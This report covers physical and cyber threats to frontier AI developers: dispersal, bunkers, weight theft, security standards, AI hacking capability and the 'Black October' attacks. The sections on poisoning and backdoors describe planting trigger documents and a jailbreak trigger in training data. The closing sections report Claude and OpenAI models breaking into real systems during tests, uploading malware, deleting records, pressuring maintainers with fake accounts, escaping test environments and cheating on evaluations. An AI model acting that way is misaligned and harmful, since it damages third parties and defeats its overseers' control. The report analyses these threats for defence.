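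Dispersal means spreading the same capacity over more, smaller sites, so that each strike destroys less. If a company splits six sites into twelve and the enemy can still hit only three, the company keeps 75% of its capacity instead of 50%. The benefit disappears if the enemy has enough drones to hit six. The company also has to pay for more land, grid connections, staff and guards.

Dispersal suits inference better than training, because separate sites can handle requests independently, while the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and work best close together. Yandex is now spreading its cloud over new independent sites in the Russian regions. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls them "secret availability zones". A small data hall in an ordinary building is easier to hide than a gigawatt campus, but Russia found many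 data centres in Kyiv office blocks.

The most ambitious plan for dispersal is in the UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) draws on six anonymous sources, including an American official and industry executives. The government had planned a single five-gigawatt campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Four of the sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of the network underground, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

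The first phase, the one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, stays where it is, with some added protection. That leaves a $30 billion target near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The other sites would still be within Iran's reach, because the mountains, in the north and north-east of the country, are closer to the Iranian coast than Abu Dhabi is. Dispersal would make it harder for Iran to knock out the whole project in one night but would not make any single building safe. Reuters could not establish how close the plan is to being final or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

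### Air defence and underground halls

Air defence is the only protection on this list that can stop a drone before it reaches its target. Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarises, points out that Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants, and that data centres are no more vulnerable to missiles than those are. He wants governments to bring data centres under the same defences rather than treat them as ordinary commercial property. This makes sense for a few very valuable sites, but interceptors are scarce, and using them to guard data centres leaves fewer for cities and air bases. Some drones will also get through, and even a near miss can cause damage, as it did the first time Amazon's site in Bahrain was damaged.

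Most data centres' defences, such as guards, fences, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, are meant for intruders and car bombs, not attacks from the air. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, calls data centres giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. That is probably true of existing buildings with wide, thin roofs, but less true of new ones. Several European data centres already operate in Cold War shelters.

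Larry Hall, who owns a bunker property firm in Kansas, told Jones that a new underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. An average-sized underground building would therefore cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Hall sells bunkers, so his figures are not neutral, but even if they are somewhat low, a bunker is a minor cost for an AI company. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $3.8 billion, so the extra $100 million for building underground would add less than 3%.

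The construction delay may matter more. Hall estimates that building underground takes more than three years, against one and a half to three above ground, and AI companies are in a hurry. Maintenance and expansion are also harder. A buried data centre still needs power and cooling, and if its substation and cooling towers are on the surface, they are as exposed as before. Burial therefore protects the data and hardware better than it protects the service, though it could still cut the recovery time after an attack from years to months. Another possible drawback for the most advanced AI projects is that a rival might attack before the bunker is finished.

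### Spare transformers and chips

A spare transformer can save its owner years of waiting for a replacement. The owner has to store it away from the substation so that one strike doesn't destroy both, and it has to fit the site, since manufacturers build many large transformers to order. Companies and grid operators could share a pool of spares if they agreed on a few standard designs. Spares would help only if the main damage was to the substation or other power equipment.

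Keeping spare AI chips in a warehouse makes much less sense, because they are expensive and lose value quickly as better ones come out. An owner would do better to install the extra chips at another site and use them for work that can stop at short notice. Russia might have more reason than an American company to stockpile chips because it has difficulty buying them, but that difficulty would also make a stockpile hard to build.

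### Who pays for the damage

Insurance pays for rebuilding, but it can't recover lost data or keep a service running. It also affects what companies build, because lenders are reluctant to finance a building that nobody will insure. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were not comfortable taking on certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. Even companies that can get cover will have to bear part of the risk.

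Yandex passed some of that risk to its customers. Around the time of the third strike, it changed its user agreement to class attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons as force majeure (events beyond its control) and disclaim liability for the consequences. CNews dates the change to 10 October and Meduza to 11 October. Yandex still suffered financially, and later that month it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The new terms give customers a strong reason to buy backups, but a small business can do little to protect a data centre and may not know which one it is using. Customers will probably also pay for better protection, since Russian experts cited by ServerNews expect data centres to raise their prices to cover physical defences, insurance and reserve sites.

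## Cyber-attacks on the developers and computers behind AI models

Hackers can bypass physical defences and steal or corrupt a model remotely. Security specialists sort such attacks by what they damage. Attacks on confidentiality expose secrets, such as the model's weights. Attacks on integrity make unauthorised changes, such as to the model's behaviour, and attacks on availability stop systems from working. Developers can usually recover from a halted computer within hours or days, but they may need months to replace a corrupted model and cannot take back a stolen one.

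### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the result of months of training and needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. A state could use the copy for its own research or its armed forces. If a criminal published it, anyone with suitable hardware could run it and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Wildeford and Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Nobody has publicly shown that it has done so, but known security lapses cast doubt on AI companies' security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with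 strong hacking abilities, on the day the company gave it to a small group of partners. The outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may never notice a theft. The file's large size offers the best chance of catching or preventing one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line could transmit that in under three minutes, but a line limited to one megabit per second would need about six months. The limit works even if nobody detects the intruder, as long as the system's legitimate output is much smaller than the model, so it suits a model that a company uses only for its own research. A public chatbot that sends a billion two-kilobyte replies a day has a daily output of two terabytes, so a limit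 low enough to stop a thief would also cut off its users.

Research ideas can fit in an email or in a departing employee's memory, so their size does not protect them. A rival with enough chips could use these ideas to build a comparable model. RAND, an American research organisation, has listed 44 ways an attacker could steal such ideas.

After a theft, the developer can fix the weakness that the thief used but cannot delete the stolen copy of the model. The loss shrinks with time because newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Theft may also make other attacks less likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that stealing models could keep China competitive if its own AI industry fell behind, and a state in that position would have less reason to bomb the data centre it was stealing from.

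### Degraded models and hidden loyalties

An attacker may corrupt a model to make it worse, or to make it secretly serve someone else while it keeps working well. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats these as separate problems because their signs are so different. Ordinary performance tests will probably reveal a degraded model, which is less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run, but a subverted model can get excellent scores on the same tests.

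The crudest kind of subversion is a political slant, which testers can find by asking the model many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works properly until it detects a certain marking on a vehicle, and then fails to attack. A model with a hidden loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for opportunities to advance a particular party's interests and conceal what it was doing.

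Backdoors exist, but hidden loyalties of this kind are still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable enough to scheme on someone's behalf, but expected that they soon would be. Models have improved quickly since then, so the judgement may not hold for much longer. It is also unclear whether someone could create such a specific loyalty by planting text on the internet, or would need direct access to the developer's training process.

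Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorists. Their list of insiders includes the company's executives, who can often override security controls and might want a very powerful model to be loyal to them personally. It also includes AI models with their own goals, which might tamper with the training of their successors. Ordinary criminals have less to gain from corrupting a model than from stealing it or demanding a ransom.

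An outsider can most easily tamper with a model through data poisoning, which means planting text in its training data, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web. But an outsider cannot be sure that the planted text will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. An insider could poison the smaller private data sets that developers use later in training, with much more control over the result. An intruder could also replace the finished weights with a different version. The developer can detect this by comparing the file's checksum, a short digital fingerprint, with one recorded earlier.

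### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be safer, because they are trained on more data and the attacker would have to plant more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the study, which was carried out by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

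The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They tested whether a model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

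A second experiment tested a more precise backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German when given a trigger. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on the percentage. The best versions switched language almost every time they were given the trigger, but still answered in English without it or when given a similar phrase.

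The team also created a more obviously dangerous backdoor by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

Anyone can write 250 web pages, but a real attacker would also have to get them past the filters on training data, whereas the researchers put their documents straight into that data. The largest model they trained from scratch was also small by frontier standards. Banerjee and Aarne take the findings to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiments tested.

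At least one example comes from outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get around the model's safety rules with it. One person working alone therefore backdoored a well-known model, though making a model ignore its rules is easier than making it sabotage a particular government's software.

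### Finding and removing a backdoor

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, spent several years studying backdoors in AI models through a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities that could be signs of a backdoor. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, and it works best on small models when there are clean ones to compare them with. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

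Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that would cause it. It was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models got bigger, but it takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for modern language models, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the way a conversation has gone.

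A detector may flag a flaw that no attacker put there. Models learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can act like planted triggers. An investigator would struggle to tell the two apart, let alone prove which country was responsible for an attack.

Developers can also try to filter out poisoned data before training. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study in which an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another study, a model learned a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared anywhere in its training data.

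Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, because a treated model may still have traces of it. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. The surest remedy is to go back to a version from before the poisoning and train again on different data. The developer could have to repeat most of a training run, and the remedy only works if someone knows which data was bad. Until then, the developer can withdraw the model or have people check what it does.

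### Sabotage of a training run

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use covert cyber-attacks, among other methods, to degrade training runs in a rival's AI project. Such an attack would achieve most if the developer didn't notice it for a long time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that developers would probably notice interference long before the run was finished, because they track a model's performance closely during training. They could then return to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

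Faulty hardware can partly show how sabotage would affect training, because it causes similar errors by accident. A defective chip sometimes miscalculates without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some of these faults look like harmless noise, while others make the model's error rate jump or permanently change its weights. In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a possible fault effectively limited the damage.

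Developers already look for hidden faults in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which many groups of chips hold copies of the same model. The copies should be identical, so the engineers regularly compare their digital fingerprints. During one run they found one machine that was silently corrupting the arithmetic. But comparing copies wouldn't reveal poisoned data or tampered code that changed every copy in the same way.

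Detectors also miss a lot of small faults. In *TrainSDC* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted numbers inside two small models during training, and their detector caught these shares of the faults:

| Numbers corrupted at once | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The detector gave only one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps, so engineers could take its warnings seriously. But it missed more than half of the smallest faults. Many of those may have done little harm, but a saboteur, unlike a broken chip, can choose which numbers to change and when.

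An intruder could also hide among the everyday failures of a large cluster, where one or two extra failures a day would not look suspicious. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, or nearly nine times a day, when the company trained on 16,000 GPUs. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the paper counts 38,236 failures with a clear cause and 5,948 without one in three months. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs that were making silent errors.

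Causing failures wouldn't achieve much, because developers have built their systems to cope with them. ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97% of the time over three months. To set ByteDance back seriously, a saboteur would have to cause far more failures than the company was already handling, and engineers would start looking for the reason.

MIRI's argument is therefore strong for sabotage that makes a model noticeably worse, but weaker when the corruption begins early and shows up late. If someone tampers with the data on day 10 of a 90-day run and the developer finds out on day 70, the last clean checkpoint is two months old. The developer may also need weeks to check its code, data and accounts before restarting, and the intruder may still have a way back in. Even so, the project would lose a few months but keep its researchers and chips. A state that wanted to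 stop the project would have to keep repeating the attack against a developer that now expected it.

The argument hardly applies to backdoors. Measuring a model's performance closely won't reveal a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and the developer has no reason to return to an earlier checkpoint if the training run seems to have gone well.

At least one insider has sabotaged the training of AI models. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of the damage were exaggerated. An outside hacker would first need to gain access to the company's systems, but the case shows that a junior employee could disrupt training at a major developer.

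Developers could make tampering much easier to detect by keeping sealed records of a training run and repeating parts of it to see whether the results match. Normally they don't match exactly even without tampering, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that keeping the records adds less than 1% to the time per step, but making training exactly repeatable adds 13% to 77%. Few developers would accept that delay for a whole frontier run. Replay would also miss poisoned data, because training on the same documents again would produce the same model.

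### Software that runs the building

An attacker who only wants to stop the computers can attack the software that assigns their work or controls their power and cooling. The operator will notice the stoppage at once but may take longer to work out that an attack caused it. Recovery can be quick if the hardware is intact and the intruder hasn't deleted the checkpoints, which is a good reason to keep a copy of them offline. Such an attack could come from a rival state or from criminals seeking a ransom.

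Much of this software already acts without waiting for a person. The ByteDance system watches for faults, removes suspect machines from a job, undoes recent code changes and brings in spare machines. It deliberately removes some healthy machines along with faulty ones, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle while it worked out exactly which were at fault. This saves a lot of time after an accident, but an intruder who gained control of such a system could use the same powers to keep stopping jobs, and operators might at first mistake the attack for a run of hardware failures. Wan and colleagues tested how the system handles faults and human error, so their results don't show how it would handle an attack.

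Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, within safety limits and supervised by staff who could take over. If a language-model agent had wider duties, such as reading maintenance reports and changing settings, an attacker could also manipulate it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to screen everything their AI models take in, including code and configuration files, partly to protect data-centre operations from such material.

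Malicious code can damage industrial machinery, as Stuxnet did to Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the AWS outage of October 2025 showed that a failure in control software can disrupt services in undamaged buildings. But the idea that someone could cripple a frontier AI project by misleading the agent that runs its cooling is still conjecture. Overheating chips slow down and then switch themselves off, so a cooling failure would normally interrupt the work without destroying the chips. MIRI adds that a project may use different kinds of hardware owned by several companies, and that operators could cut the power before an attack had spread to all of it. It expects such attacks to slow a project at most.

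### The five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the scale that people in the field use to describe how well a developer is protected. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker:

| Level | Whom the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
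| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the leading developers to be broadly at that level, but this was one writer's assessment, not the result of an inspection. The contractor incident at Anthropic suggests that the rating may be too high, since a company at SL3 should be able to stop insiders. Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4. It lets only approved programs run on certain systems and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in software and SL4 calls for hardware. If the assessment is right, a determined state could probably break into any leading developer's systems.

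### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is a first draft from a nonprofit task force, which consulted security staff from the main AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so the draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

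They have in mind a state attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It can spend years on the attack, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that its intelligence services have built up over decades. They expect a company to need protection against such an attacker as it approaches fully automated AI research, when its most valuable models may be the ones it does not release.

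Their main requirement is to disconnect the whole system from outside networks. The weights stay in even more isolated areas within it, called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Only tested and approved code can run there, so researchers can't experiment freely on the most sensitive models. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Nobody may be there alone, and people with the highest clearance go through fresh background checks every 13 months. Data from outside has to wait in a separate area for screening.

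Companies can't buy all of this today. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough to keep out foreign agents, so governments may have to help. They also accept that no existing screening method is good enough to keep out a sophisticated attacker's poisoned data, so a developer could follow the entire draft and still end up with a backdoored model.

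Some of the requirements make a project more vulnerable to bombing. Enclaves can't exchange large amounts of data over a network, so developers may be unable to spread a training run over several sites. They could still carry checkpoints to another enclave on encrypted disks, but they could continue the run after a strike only if that enclave had enough chips.

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for how much SL5 would slow research, and there is no good estimate elsewhere. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes several ways it could do so. Researchers might be unable to take large results out of an experiment in case they revealed something about the weights, which would especially hinder those studying how models work inside. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see less of other teams' work. They might also lose the help of the newest models, which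 will matter more as those models take over more of the research. To limit this last problem, the draft lets AI models run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves.

A company that accepted these delays alone could fall behind its competitors. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, although nothing less would give real assurance of safety. A government could remove the disadvantage at home by imposing the same rules on every developer, but they would still be competing with companies abroad.

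## What AI changes in cyber-attack and cyber-defence

RAND based its security levels on the assumption that highly skilled hackers are scarce and mostly work for states. AI is making that skill less scarce, so a developer may now need defences against criminals that it once needed only against states. AI also helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Which side gains more depends largely on whether defenders can install the fixes before attackers exploit the vulnerabilities.

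### From a flaw to a repair

Almost every large program contains flaws that could let a hacker in. A hacker who finds one has to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. To fix it, the software's maker has to write a patch and every user has to install it. AI speeds up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing patches. It speeds up installation less, because careful owners first test that a patch won't break a working system, then wait for a quiet time to restart their machines.

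If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit after a flaw becomes public, a company that installs the patch in 20 days is protected before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company's patching time to 15, the company is exposed for two weeks, even though both sides have become faster.

Researchers using AI models found two flaws that had been in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, for a decade. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later, CISA listed them as under attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair their systems. *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (Global Rift, 2026) says that attackers moved within hours, which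 is possible if CISA missed the first attempts. Even an agency that met the deadline may have been exposed for days.

Software makers will soon have less time to fix flaws too. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's security team will publish the flaws it finds 90 days after telling the maker, and will cut that to 30 days in 2028. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with AI would soon find the same flaws anyway, but it will hurt the users of any product whose maker can't keep up.

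Old industrial and military systems are the slowest to get repairs. A power station may run the same control computers for decades, and their manufacturer may stop writing patches in that time. Installing a patch can also mean shutting down the plant. Armed forces may have to recertify a system after changing it, and they can't easily update a ship at sea. A breach can also delay repairs. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that application updates stopped on Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform, after it was discovered that hackers had broken in. A new AI data centre also has industrial controllers in its power and cooling systems, so the latest chips may depend on equipment that the owner rarely patches.

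States already attack such systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

### What the models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. Its hardest is called Zero Energy. These results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), press reports on that test and, for the two older ranges, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*:

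| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a well-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

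No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. AISI built a weak path into that range for models to find, but left none in Zero Energy, which took five months to build. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. They devised and tested their own ideas and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

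The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zeljka Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no human or AI responding to alarms. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and the software lacked patches issued since September. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

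Getting in unnoticed may be harder. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold, which is defined partly as being able to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's view. The disagreement may be due to differences in what each tester counts as hardened, and to the mistake in AISI's network.

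Another test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a working exploit for a flaw that the testers give it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original version but 39% on one made from flaws of the previous three months. Models may have learned about the older flaws in training, so the lower score is a better guide to how an attacker would do with a flaw that defenders are still racing to patch. But an attacker who can try several new flaws may need only one working exploit.

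AISI also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it was 16 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Models released in the spring did better than either trend predicted. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' abilities, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. But AISI also limits each model to a small amount of computing on these tasks, which understates their abilities.

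### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude against roughly 30 companies and governments. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports that, according to Anthropic, AI automated up to 80–90% of the work. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale attack run mostly by AI.

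Reports of such attacks have since become more common. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks between January and mid-November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. In 79 of them, AI itself carried out attack work, alone or with some human direction, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. The tracker counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder. It also probably misses many cases, because an AI company can spot hackers using its own service but can't see what they do with a model they have downloaded.

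The best example of how AI has changed the economics of hacking is an attack that began on 25 September 2026, when a hacker sent AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, without further work from the hacker. The AI cost about $5,000.

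An attack is worth making if *pv* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what a successful break-in is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of each attempt. In this case, *c* was about $4 and *p* about one in twelve, so the campaign would have paid for its AI if the average victim was worth more than about $50. If a human hacker's time had cost $500 per target, the threshold would have been $6,000. AI therefore makes it profitable to attack organisations that used to be too small. The $5,000 doesn't include the hacker's own time in setting up the agents or selling what they stole, so the true threshold was higher than $50.

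Some attackers keep a person in charge. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who approved the AI's work as it went along and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. In another campaign, a hacker or group called CyberXero used Claude Code to help steal over 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

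### Black October

"Black October" is the cybersecurity industry's name for a wave of attacks in October 2026 that hit hundreds of companies and institutions. Ma lists the US Federal Election Commission, Sony, Oracle Health and the State Bank of India among the victims. Hackers also turned up the temperature in freezers across Europe and at American military bases until the food spoiled.

Evidence links AI to parts of the wave. In the campaign that began in September, the AI agents breached Deere, one of the best-known victims, and other companies. In mid-October, a hacker used an AI model to attack the coding platform OpenCode and broke into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, but the attackers who exploited them may not have used it.

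Ma gives no evidence that AI was used against most of the other victims. These include the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, from which North Korean hackers took $6.3 billion in the largest theft of the month. Lake reports that human error caused some of October's incidents and AI models acting without authorisation caused others. AI clearly made some of the attacks easier, but nobody has shown that it caused the wave.

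### Models that broke into real systems during tests

AI can also attack someone by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

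Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

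Anthropic first reported three of the cases on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. None of the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

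A state that suffered such an attack could probably trace it to an American company but would struggle to tell whether anyone had intended it. The company might not even know about the attack. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, and found it only in August. Until then, the company could have sincerely but wrongly denied the attack. Even the full record might not settle the matter, since Anthropic changed its mind about what the record showed. A state that had attacked deliberately could also blame a runaway test.

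Governments run these tests too. In July, during a test by AISI, a British government agency, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's volunteer maintainers to accept it. They refused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the model had been given internet access deliberately. If the model had targeted another country's foreign ministry, Britain would have had to explain why one of its agencies was attacking that ministry.

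An attack can also become public before its source does. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Fortune reported on the defence on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed the next day that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a crisis between two governments, even a day could be a long time to wait to learn the source of an attack.

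Better isolation would prevent most such accidents. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its internet access controls and now monitors tests as they run. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch behaviour like that in its four cases. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about being in a simulation misled it.

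### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong model before attackers can. Anthropic began the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The programme lets selected companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. By October, it had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic was also offering models with reduced safeguards to more security teams by then.

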